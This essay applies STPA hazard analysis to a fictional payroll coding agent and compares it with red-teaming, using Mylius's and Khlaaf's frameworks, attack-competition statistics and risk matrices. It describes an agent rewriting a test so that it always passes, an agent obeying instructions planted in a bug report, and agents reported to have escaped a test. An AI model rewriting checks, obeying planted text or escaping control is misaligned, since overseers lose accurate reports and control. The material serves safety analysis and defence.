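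*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) contains a similar pair of constraints for frontier AI. The hazard is that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. One constraint requires the safeguards to match or exceed them at all times. The other requires the system to detect a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Both are sensible and quick to write, but they assume that somebody can measure what the model can do, and meeting them may take years of research.

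### Step 2: the control structure

The team now draws a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands in the system. Arrows for commands point down the page, from those with more authority to those with less, and arrows for feedback point up. The table contains the same information.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: the AI company that trained the model | Replace the model with a new version | Usage records; complaints from the payroll company |
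| Operator: the payroll company's engineer on duty | Give the agent a task; halt all releases; restore an old version | The agent's reports; alarms from the monitors |
| Agent | Edit code; run programs; release a change | Test results; news that a release has gone through |
| Release pipeline: a program that tests changes and installs them | Reject a change; install it on customers' servers | Test results; the version on each server |
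| Monitors: programs that watch the live software | Halt a release after too many errors | Error messages from the live software |

The live payroll software is at the bottom of the diagram and sends payment orders to banks. The banks are outside the system's boundary because the company cannot control them.

An arrow in the diagram means that someone can send a command, which may not be obeyed. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can be enough to reveal a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe command. To check for this, the team works out what each controller has to know to carry out its responsibilities. The engineer is responsible for halting a bad release, so she has to know when payments are going wrong. But she can't tell from anything in the right-hand column whether the right people received the right amounts, because the monitors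 only count error messages.

Suppose that the team overlooks this gap. The later steps should still reveal it.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. For each command, the team considers four possibilities: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when they should not, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The table shows this analysis for three of the commands.

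| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent releases a change | U-1: The agent does not release a finished repair while the live software is sending wrong payments (H-1) | U-2: The agent releases a change that can repeat payments which a bank is still processing (H-1). U-3: The agent releases a change that exposes bank details (H-3) | U-4: The agent releases a change while customers are running their payroll (H-1, H-2) | Not applicable, because a release is a single order |
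| Engineer halts all releases | U-5: The engineer does not halt releases while a new version that exposes bank details is spreading (H-3) | U-6: The engineer halts releases while customers who cannot send payments are waiting for a repair (H-2) | U-7: The engineer halts releases only after a faulty version has reached every customer (H-1, H-2, H-3) | U-8: The engineer lifts the halt while the faulty change is still in the queue (H-1, H-2, H-3) |
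| Developer replaces the model | U-9: The developer does not replace a version that it knows to write insecure code (H-3) | U-10: The developer switches to a version that the payroll company has not tested, while the agent can still release changes (H-1, H-2, H-3) | U-11: The developer replaces the model when the agent is halfway through a change (H-1) | Not applicable, because the switch is a single order |

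Each entry needs a context. "The agent releases a change" is useless as an entry because releasing changes is the agent's job. The context should describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes about it. "The agent releases a change that it wrongly considers harmless" includes a cause of the action, and causes belong in the next step.

The team includes an entry even if a safeguard already exists. Leveson and Thomas would keep U-2 even if the pipeline tests every change, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the tests miss the problem.

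While working on the agent's other commands, the team writes down U-12, in which the agent runs a program on another company's computer without permission. This doesn't lead to any of the three hazards. According to the handbook, an unsafe control action without a hazard is a sign that the list of hazards is incomplete, so the team goes back to step 1. It adds L-4, "other organisations suffer damage", and H-4, "the system uses other organisations' computers without permission". People who think of the agent as a tool for payroll software could easily leave these out. Something like H-4 happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

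### Step 4: the scenarios that cause them

In the last step, the team explains how each unsafe control action could occur. The controller may have broken down, followed a bad procedure or a bad command from a higher-level controller, or had an incorrect model of the situation. The team also looks for cases where a controller gives the right command but nothing happens.

**S-1 (causes U-2).** Customers complain that payments sometimes hang. The engineer tells the agent to make the software send a payment again if the bank has not answered within 30 seconds. The agent does this without introducing a bug. The change passes every test in the pipeline because the simulated bank used for testing answers at once. On the last working day of the month, a real bank takes 45 seconds to answer, which its contract allows. The software sends each payment again, and the bank makes both payments. The monitors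 raise no alert because the payments all succeed and produce no error messages.

In S-1, no component fails and the agent does what it was told. A team listing component failures would include the agent introducing a bug, the test server crashing, the connection to the bank dropping, and a monitor no longer working, but the company could prevent all of these and still pay everybody twice.

The engineer gave a bad instruction because she assumed that silence from a bank meant the payment was lost, and nothing in the system showed otherwise. A colleague in her place would probably have given the same instruction. The *STPA Handbook* describes a real case of this kind from the ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the parked cars moved with them, and the devices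 disabled the cars as designed. The cars then blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

**S-2 (causes U-2).** After this incident, the company adds a test for repeated payments. Months later, the engineer tells the agent to make all the tests pass. The agent rewrites the repeated-payment test so that it always passes, then releases a change that repeats payments.

**S-3 (causes U-5).** A new version writes bank details into a log that anyone can read online. A monitor raises an alarm, but it has already raised 40 false alarms that night and the engineer does not open this one.

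**S-4 (a correct command that is not carried out).** The engineer halts all releases in time, but some customers' servers have already downloaded the faulty version and install it at midnight.

**S-5 (causes U-3).** An outsider submits a bug report that contains instructions for the agent. The agent treats them as part of its task and releases a change that sends the outsider bank details. To cover attacks like this, the handbook adds a question to each part of step 4 about whether an adversary could cause the same problem.

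The team writes safety requirements based on the scenarios. Anyone who wonders why a requirement exists can trace it back to a hazard, and from there to the losses.

| Safety requirement | Scenario | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1: Before repeating a payment, the software must ask the bank what happened to the first one | S-1 | U-2 | H-1 |
| R-2: The monitors must compare the payments sent with those ordered, and tell the engineer about any difference | S-1, S-2 | U-2 | H-1 |
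| R-3: The agent must not be able to change the tests that protect payments | S-2 | U-2 | H-1 |
| R-4: The monitors must halt a release themselves if they find bank details in a public log | S-3 | U-5 | H-3 |
| R-5: A halt must also stop versions that servers have downloaded but not yet installed | S-4 | None | H-1, H-2, H-3 |
| R-6: A person must approve any change to the code that handles bank details | S-5 | U-3 | H-3 |

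R-2 fills the gap the team overlooked in step 2. U-12 and several other entries in the table still need scenarios.

### Mylius's analysis of a frontier AI company

Mylius published a longer example in 2025. In it, an AI company lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness run research experiments on confidential code, while staff and other programs check the agent's work. Mylius took the set-up from a safety case sketch that Korbak and colleagues had published earlier that year, and did not examine a working system. He counted 18 hazards and followed one of them, a leak of sensitive data, through four unsafe control actions.

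He also found causes outside the model. In one scenario, the company detects a problem but delays shutting the agent down because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. Other scenarios involve an ordinary software bug and a mistaken assumption about how reliable human checkers are.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, but his evidence is limited. He compared his results with the safety case sketch, which Korbak and colleagues had not meant to be exhaustive, and he did not ask a second group to brainstorm about the same system. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also assumed that threat modelling had already produced the list of hazards, so his exercise shows how STPA helps to explain known hazards but gives little evidence of whether STPA would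 have found them.

Two of his four unsafe control actions do not quite fit the handbook's definition. One is a command that has no effect, and the other is a wrong answer that a controller receives. Leveson and Thomas would handle both in step 4. The slip seems harmless, because his analysis still found the causes.

Mylius thanks ten reviewers, including John Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook. Benjamin Hilton, who supervised the project, had co-written the safety case sketch. The work therefore had input from people who knew the method and people who knew the scenario, but Mylius does not report that anyone repeated the analysis independently. He recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers.

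### An earlier framework for code-writing models

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed Codex. Codex suggested code for a programmer to accept or reject, at a time when such models could not yet release anything themselves.

The analysis began with tests of what Codex could do. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. The next step was to look for hazards from six "hazard sources": applications, alignment, system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. The analysis also defined four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement with serious consequences.

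Each hazard received a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Together these determined who had to make a decision. The paper gives three simplified entries:

| Hazard | Rating before controls | Main controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps hostile groups to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | Limits on how much people can use it and on the helper functions it writes | 3E: acceptable with management review |
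| Codex writes code that encodes bias | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Usage policies; blocked outputs; better training data | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has some | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | Code-analysis tools; targeted training; documentation | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |

The entries are much easier to challenge than a general statement that a model carries risks. In the first row, for example, the controls lower the severity rating from catastrophic to major. Limits on use could make a weapon harder to build, but it is hard to see how they would make it less deadly. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that they often had no figures for likelihood, and that it was still an open question how much each control reduces the risk.

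The paper rates the first hazard improbable because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code, and it warns that the risk might grow as models improve. That rating doesn't apply to an agent that writes and releases whole programs. Some of the controls are also out of date. The paper suggests highlighting the model's code and adding delays that encourage programmers to review it, to keep them from "falling asleep at the wheel", but at the payroll company no one is supervising the agent when it releases a change.

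A year later, Khlaaf criticised the framework herself. She wrote that its hazard sources were "too general" for finding hazards systematically, and that it was unclear how to apply it across many uses. The payroll example supports her criticism. Double payments would fit under "system design", but that heading would not lead anyone to think of them. A team that has to ask when releasing a change would be dangerous is more likely to do so. In the same paper, Khlaaf names STPA among the techniques that analysts also need for behaviour that arises when parts of a system interact. She kept the 2022 losses and severity categories, so her criticism concerned how to find hazards rather than how to record them.

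### What goes wrong

**The control structure can be too narrow.** If the payroll team had stopped its diagram at the release pipeline, it would have analysed how code reaches customers but not what the code does with their money, and it would have missed S-1. One sign of this mistake is a complaint or near miss that matches no arrow in the diagram. Another is that everyone in the diagram is junior. A team that reports to the head of engineering may hesitate to include her as a controller, even if she sets the deadlines that make people skip checks. Mylius included pressure from management but left out everything that happens before the company deploys its agent. He notes that a real analysis would need to include further security measures in the diagram.

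**Drawing the model as a single box can hide its behaviour.** As with the pharmacy's dosage assistant, analysts may be unable to explain why a model gave a dangerous command. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to machines that learn by trial and error, says that STPA's steps fit engineered components clearly, but that analysts have to reinterpret them for behaviour a neural network has learned.

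An example from the handbook shows the difference. A navy pilot followed orders to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software, as designed, fired a live missile from a better position. Somebody had written that rule, so an analyst could have found it by asking. A coding agent may have learned to substitute a "better" action in a similar way, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

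This problem is easy to spot in a finished analysis, because scenarios end with "the model decided to" and the only requirement that follows is to train the model better. In the handbook, a scenario that does not explain why a controller received bad information carries the note "This scenario needs to be finished." With a language model, the team often can't finish it. In S-2, training may have rewarded the agent for passing tests, but nobody at the payroll company can confirm this. The team can still assume that the agent will eventually give any command its permissions allow, at the worst possible time. It can then write requirements for the parts around the agent, such as R-3, which works whatever the agent's reason for rewriting the test.

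If the team applied that approach to every command, the agent could do nothing without approval and the company would have little reason to use it. The team therefore has to decide which commands are dangerous enough to restrict, and to do that it still needs to know something about the model.

**There is no rule for stopping.** Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that the table needs no fifth column. But a team can always think of another context for a cell or another scenario for an entry. The handbook's tutorial on the method does not explain when to stop, and one of its lists of causes ends in "Etc." The analysis also grows quickly. Mylius's commands are numbered up to at least 24, which makes at least 96 cells before any scenarios are written.

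In practice, teams stop when they run out of time, leaving the early entries detailed and the later ones thin or missing. Teams would do better to agree on a stopping rule at the start. For each unsafe control action, the payroll team could require a scenario for every type of cause in step 4 or a written reason for omitting it. It could then give the analysis to someone new for a day and stop if that person adds no requirements. Mylius suggests choosing the losses that matter most and following only the entries that lead to them. That saves time, but the team should list the entries it dropped.

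A language model could reduce the work of filling in the cells. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which treats such tools as systems with hazards of their own, says that the effort the method takes, rather than its value, limits its use. One hazard it lists is a model call that nobody logs. If the payroll company let its own agent write the analysis, the company would need to record which entries the agent wrote and have a person check the row about the agent's releases with particular care.

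**The results depend on the analyst.** Only someone who knows that banks are slow at the end of the month is likely to write S-1. The team can invite such a person, but only if it knows it needs one. Skill with the method matters too. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) tells newcomers that they need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough within a few weeks. AI companies employ few such people, so the two estimates may differ less than they seem to.

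Mylius responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that data on frontier AI are sparse and that expert judgement may be the best method available. This is a good answer to people who want probabilities, but it does not help a manager who receives different lists from two competent teams. The manager could combine the lists and look closely at the differences. If one team has five entries about the engineer and the other has none, the second team probably treated the engineer as a safeguard and forgot that she also gives commands.

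### Whether STPA prevents harm

No trial has shown that STPA prevents harm from frontier models, so a sceptical AI company could reasonably ask why its engineers should spend time on STPA instead of on more testing.

Supporters point to STPA's use in other industries. According to Mylius, companies use it widely in aviation, car-making, rail and defence. Investigators have also applied a related method, which uses the same kind of diagram, to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Widespread use shows that engineers find STPA practical, but not that it prevents accidents.

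In the introduction to the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson makes the stronger claim that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, and took less time and money. In some of these comparisons, she writes, there had been a real accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA identified its cause. Those cases are the most persuasive evidence, because the analysts could not work backwards from a known answer. But Leveson invented the method, and the introduction gives no figures and refers readers to presentations at STPA workshops. Google's pilot, in which STPA found defects behind several past incidents, is not fully independent either, because Thomas co-wrote the report on it.

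The company could instead use workshops and expert forecasts, as frontier developers do now, but these have no better record, and Mylius cites no trial of them. He proposes a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing list and track the cost. The pilot would be cheap compared with training a frontier model.

The company could make this pilot more informative by borrowing the hidden-accident test. Most AI companies presumably have had near misses that outsiders don't know about. The company could describe one of its systems as it was before such an incident and give the description to two teams who don't know what happened. One team would use STPA and the other would hold the usual workshop, with the same number of hours. The company would then check which team had written down the cause. It would also need to count each team's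 false leads, because a long enough list is likely to include the real cause anyway.

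## Using red-teaming without mistaking it for hazard analysis

AI companies often mention red-teaming when they explain how they look for dangers in a model. Khlaaf and Myers West object that companies use it in place of hazard analysis. How serious this problem is depends on what red-teaming can find and what a company does with the findings.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to 1812, when the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to find weaknesses in classified systems by playing the attacker. After the September 2001 attacks,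 the US military also trained officers to challenge the assumptions behind their own side's plans.

Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming should mainly mean questioning a plan before anyone carries it out. They complain that security engineers had already narrowed the term to playing the adversary. The security exercise that Khlaaf takes as the standard is therefore a later meaning of the term.

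Khlaaf's examples of the AI meaning of red-teaming include two papers from 2022. In one of them, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, automated the process. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, which raised the rate to over 40%. But 78% of the new questions contained the same word, because the model had learned to repeat one successful approach.

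For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts. The researchers did not define "harmful" and let the workers judge for themselves. Reviewers who later rated a sample of the conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, with an agreement score of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

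### Boundary and stress testing

Khlaaf would call this work boundary or stress testing. In ordinary software, boundary testers try values at the edge of what a program should handle, and stress testers overload it. At the fictional payroll company, a change made the software repeat any payment that a bank had not answered within 30 seconds. A boundary tester would have simulated banks that answer after 29, 30 and 31 seconds, and would have seen the 31-second bank pay twice.

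The test is easy to design because the specification sets the limit at 30. Testers can't pick requests just inside and just outside the limits of a language model's behaviour, because nobody has written those limits down. The term "boundary testing" therefore describes what the AI researchers wanted to find better than how they could find it.

The name also leaves out the opponent. A crowdworker whose first attack fails will try another, unlike a slow bank whose first delay has no effect. Khlaaf says these papers explore the harms a model might do but do not measure its readiness to resist attack. That is only partly true of Ganguli and colleagues' paper, which roughly measured resistance by comparing four types of model in three sizes. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend.

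### What a red-team exercise leaves out

The engineers' main objection is that red-teaming, whatever it is called, doesn't produce a list of hazards. Suppose the payroll company hires ten testers for two weeks to make its coding agent misbehave, and they come back with 40 transcripts of the agent doing something wrong. The company has learned only that these 40 things can happen.

The testers tried only what occurred to them. Unless somebody told them how the company uses the agent, they also can't say whether a failure would cost a customer money or only look bad. Khlaaf and Myers West put most weight on this point, arguing that AI red-teaming ignores the context needed to measure harm and so cannot show that a system meets its safety requirements.

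The transcripts also don't show how much of the range of possible attacks the red team covered. Ganguli and colleagues observed no attacks that asked for harmful code, even though their models had learned from computer code as well as prose. They also knew from informal testing inside Anthropic about successful types of attack that the crowdworkers had not found. An outside reader of the dataset would have had no way of knowing about these attacks.

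Finally, the testers had no rule for deciding when they had done enough. They stopped because the two weeks were over.

More time might not have revealed the double payments, because the agent caused them by doing what the engineer asked. A tester who saw the agent add the 30-second rule would have recorded a success.

Some of this criticism applies to hazard analysis too, since STPA also depends on its analysts and has no rule for when to stop. But gaps are easier to see in a hazard analysis than in a folder of red-teaming transcripts, which doesn't show what nobody tried. If nobody has considered what happens when the engineer lifts a halt too soon, the table of unsafe control actions has an empty cell that a reviewer can ask about.

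### What large exercises have found

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises included tests of models from OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Anthropic, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Two of them lasted six or seven months before the model's release. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested.

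All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led the company to withhold the model. A company can fix a problem and then release the model, so this doesn't prove that the exercises were just for show. But the companies often gave no details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether they had worked. The researchers suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while an external team may recommend it but lack the power to insist. They chose cases that companies had made public, all from before 2024, and acknowledge that companies may do more in private.

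Later exercises were much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. On a selected set of the attacks, a single try succeeded for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

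The UK's AI Security Institute and frontier AI companies sponsored another competition, on attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks by 464 participants. That is 3% of their 271,588 conversations with the agents and 13% of the 67,634 attempts they submitted for judging. Both percentages are correct, so a company could make its agent look more secure by quoting only the lower one.

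*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), which updates the 2025 International AI Safety Report, gives another figure, based on what developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time, and the rate had been falling slightly.

These exercises are good evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards of the models tested. They can also help a buyer compare two models that faced the same attackers. The 2026 organisers chose 37 target behaviours, which gave their competition a clearer scope than an invitation to make a model behave badly. A payroll company would still need to know whether any of the 37 resembles what its own agent could do to its customers.

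### How developers look for hazards

If red-teaming doesn't produce the list of hazards, another method has to. Mylius contrasts the workshops and expert discussions in developers' safety frameworks with international risk-management guidelines, which ask organisations to identify risks systematically.

Workshops are a reasonable way to start, but experts tend to name the dangers they already study. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, mainly focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. All of these deserve attention, but people in a workshop on them would be unlikely to think of a slow bank. If the company then tells its red team to concentrate on the workshop's list, the testing will have the same gaps.

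Mylius relied on published documents, but a company could be doing careful hazard analysis without describing it, and outsiders can't easily check. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD study of 20 organisations, which found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes.

### The case for open-ended attack

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it finds failures no analyst would have listed. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of attacks into 20 categories, "Other" was a common choice, which suggests that a fixed list would have missed many of them. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, each of the six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But those methods were mostly automatic toxicity scores, user ratings and question-answering tests. None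 was a hazard analysis, so the finding shows only that red-teaming adds something to benchmarks. Nobody has run the comparison needed to settle whether red-teaming or a good hazard analysis works better.

A stronger argument is that attackers adapt. An attacker who reads a company's list of forbidden requests will try something else, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models. Ganguli and colleagues show directly that fixed tests can mislead. Anthropic's earlier work with a fixed set of prompts had found that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it much less toxic, but when crowdworkers attacked models with and without those instructions, the instructions made little difference. A company that relied on the fixed tests would have overestimated how well the instructions protected against deliberate attacks.

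Automation can widen the search. In the dataset that Perez and colleagues used for comparison, 36% of the questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot were themselves offensive. The share among the machine-written questions ranged from about 2% to 19%, so the machine uncovered more cases in which a polite question got an offensive answer. But it could only find what its classifier recognised as offensive, and the question-writer that repeated one word shows how a large number of tests can cover very little. Perez and colleagues themselves say that a clean result is evidence only about the kinds of question they tested. (Nor does a count of failed attacks give a failure rate, because attackers don't choose their requests the way ordinary users do.)

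Developers also object that critics describe red-teaming as if companies did nothing else. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own practice, describes testers who work from a structured set of threat models and attack whole products instead of the model alone. This answers much of the complaint about context, at least for Microsoft, because a product has users and a purpose.

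For biological weapons, the largest developers have come close to following the order that engineers want. They named the danger in advance, then ran capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models might help someone make such a weapon, so they added safeguards as a precaution. Red-teamers can then test whether those safeguards stop a model from giving that help. The engineers' objection is much weaker here than for harms that no one identified in advance.

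### Testing the controls on a coding agent

Red-teaming and hazard analysis fit together if the analysis comes first and the testers use it to decide what to attempt. The payroll company already has a list of hazards and safety requirements meant to prevent them, so its testers can try to bring about each hazard despite the controls. The table shows how the company might record this, with invented results.

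| Hazard | Test | Result | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1: The system sends payments that differ from customers' orders | On a copy of the live system, testers insert 20 wrong payments to see whether the monitors report them | The monitors report 18 and miss two that cancel out in the total | The end of the month, when thousands of payrolls run at once |
| H-1 | Testers give the agent 200 tasks that it could finish sooner by weakening a protected test | The agent tries to do so in 14 tasks, and the block holds every time | Other files that the tests depend on, such as the simulated bank |
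| H-3: People without permission can read bank details | Two outsiders have ten days to get the agent to release a change that exposes bank details | Three such changes reach the person who approves releases; she rejects two and passes one | Attackers with months to spare; an approver at the end of a long shift |
| H-3 | Testers stage a leak at night without warning the staff | The monitors halt the release after four minutes; the engineer reads the alarm after fifty | Bank details in a format that the monitors don't recognise |
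| H-4: The system uses other organisations' computers without permission | None yet | None | Everything |

Only some of these tests need an attacker. The wrong payments in the first row test a monitor, and it doesn't matter whether an agent or a programmer caused them. The staged leak is red-teaming in the sense that Khlaaf wants to preserve, because it tests whether the company notices and responds. In the third row, the weak control is a person. Retraining the model might mean fewer harmful changes reach her, but the company should also find out why she approved one.

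The last row may be the most valuable, because it records that the company knows of a hazard and has done nothing about it. A report that listed only the testers' findings would leave that out.

Testers should still have some time to attack without instructions, because the analysis will have gaps. Suppose the agent can't change a protected test, so it asks the engineer to remove the protection, and she agrees because the request looks routine. Nobody had listed this possibility in the analysis. The company could do what AI developers usually do after red-teaming and train the agent not to make such requests. That might stop this request without stopping similar ones.

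The team would do better to use the surprise to add an unsafe control action to the hazard analysis: the engineer removes the protection from a test while the agent has a change waiting. The team can then ask which other safeguards somebody could switch off at the agent's request. It might decide that only a person outside the release team may remove any of them, a rule that would hold even if the agent learned to ask more persuasively.

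Majumdar and colleagues recommend part of this process. They want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix causes no new problem. They call red-teaming without this follow-up a performance. They would also start before anyone builds the system, by asking what it must never be allowed to do, which an engineer would recognise as the beginning of a hazard analysis. Few organisations seem to take surprises back to the analysis. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found even leading companies often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

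A developer of a general-purpose model can keep a similar table, but its rows have to include assumptions about who has access to the model and with what tools. They should also specify whether the safeguards were on, because expert red-teamers sometimes receive a version of the model without them. Dangerous instructions from that version are evidence of the model's abilities, while the same instructions from the public version mean that a control has failed. A report that mixes the two kinds of result can make the developer's safeguards look much worse or much better than they are.

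### Signs that a red-team report has replaced the analysis

The question bank in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* covers what to ask before, during and after an exercise. One question is how the organisers identified the vulnerability that they asked testers to look for. If the answer is a hazard analysis, a reader can go and check it. Several features of a report suggest that there isn't one:

- It gives the number of testers, hours or attacks, but no list of hazards that the testers were trying to bring about.
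- It doesn't specify which version of the system they tested, what tools the model had, or who the users would be.
- Every finding is something the model wrote. None concerns an alarm that nobody read or an approver who was in a hurry.
- The exercise ended on a fixed date, and the report doesn't mention what the testers had no time to try.
- Every fix is more training or another filter. A company that has analysed its whole system would normally also find permissions to remove or procedures to change.
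- It treats the lack of successful attacks as proof that the system is safe.

None of these is conclusive alone. Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of a successful attack can help the next attacker, but that reason rarely applies to the list of hazards. The payroll company could publish the first column of its table and a general description of the last without telling anyone how to steal bank details. Customers could then see that nobody has yet tested whether the agent will break into other people's computers.

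## Estimating risk and deciding how much is acceptable

Engineers estimate the risk of each hazard and compare it with a limit so that a hospital can decide which hazards to deal with first and when it has done enough about them. The critics complain mostly about the limit, because they think AI developers have either failed to set one or had no right to set one. But a limit is of little use without an estimate of the risk, and the critics offer less help with making that estimate.

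### A skin-cancer classifier rated 2B

MIL-STD-882, the US military's system-safety standard, sorts hazards with a *risk matrix*, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Khlaaf applies a version of this matrix to AI. She gives a 2B rating to the skin-cancer classifier whose training data causes it to miss cancers in patients who aren't white.

In the risk code 2B, the 2 stands for "critical", the second of four severity categories, which includes discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm and serious errors that affect many people. The B stands for "probable", the second of five likelihood levels from frequent to improbable. In the earlier framework for Codex, which used the same codes, 2B meant "unacceptable, stop operations".

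Another assessor could reasonably dispute the severity rating of 2, because a missed melanoma can kill and Khlaaf's definitions put death in category 1. Perhaps she was rating the usual outcome, a late diagnosis, but the entry doesn't specify whether to rate the usual outcome or the worst one. An organisation that uses a matrix should decide this at the start, or its ratings will depend on who assigns them.

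Khlaaf describes the rating as based on the "product" of probability and severity, but a rating such as 2B combines a number and a letter, which can't be multiplied. The matrix only puts hazards in order. A 2B hazard is worse than a 2C, which is less likely, and worse than a 3B, which is less severe. Whoever draws up the matrix has to judge whether it is also worse than a 1D, a remote chance of a death. Replacing the letters with numbers doesn't help, because the step from one severity category to the next might be a tenfold increase in harm or a thousandfold one. A manager also can't add up ratings to find out whether thirty hazards at 3C are together worse than one at 2B.

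Khlaaf's framework doesn't explain how to determine likelihood, a step that AI developers also find hard. She puts the question outside the scope of her paper and writes that it needs new techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. She asks assessors to recalculate each rating after every round of mitigations, but in her own example the cells for the mitigations and the new rating are empty.

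The step is possible for this classifier. A clinic could test it on 200 images of biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin. If it missed 50 (these figures are invented), a clinic that saw eight such cancers a year could expect to miss two of them. People can dispute that estimate more easily than the word "probable". The estimate can also be multiplied by the number of clinics, which the letter leaves out. In a thousand similar clinics, the same classifier would miss 2,000 cancers a year. A general-purpose model is much harder to rate, because nobody can collect a fair sample of the questions people will ask it, and there is often no test like a biopsy to establish the right answer.

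### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who want a number instead of a letter often work backwards from the harm they will tolerate. They calculate how reliable a safeguard has to be and express the result as a *safety integrity level* (SIL). Khlaaf and Myers West give the levels as follows:

| Level | Probability that the safeguard fails on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
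| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A "demand" is an occasion when the safeguard has to work. The risk reduction factor is how many times rarer the safeguard makes the harm.

Suppose that about once a year the pharmacy's dosage assistant states a fatal dose and the pharmacist doesn't notice. A separate program, the guard, compares every dose with the patient's weight and should block the fatal one. The hospital will tolerate one death from this cause in 5,000 years. Even at that rate, 5,000 hospitals using the same software would together have one death a year on average.

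Without the guard there would be one death a year, so the guard has to make deaths 5,000 times rarer. This means it can fail on at most one demand in 5,000, or 0.02%. The hospital therefore needs a SIL 3 guard, which fails on between 0.01% and 0.1% of demands.

The result depends on the assumption of one fatal answer a year. If the supplier updates the model and fatal answers become ten times as common, the same guard will let through one fatal answer every 500 years. The hospital would then need a risk reduction factor of 50,000, which is SIL 4.

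To judge whether the guard is good enough, the hospital would first check how programmers built it, because engineers require stricter development techniques at higher levels. If the guard is itself a machine-learning model, many of those techniques don't apply, and the hospital has to rely heavily on trials.

Suppose the hospital runs *n* trials and the guard passes them all. If the guard's true failure probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. To lower this bound to 0.0002, it needs 15,000 trials without a failure. If the guard failed once, the hospital would need about 24,000.

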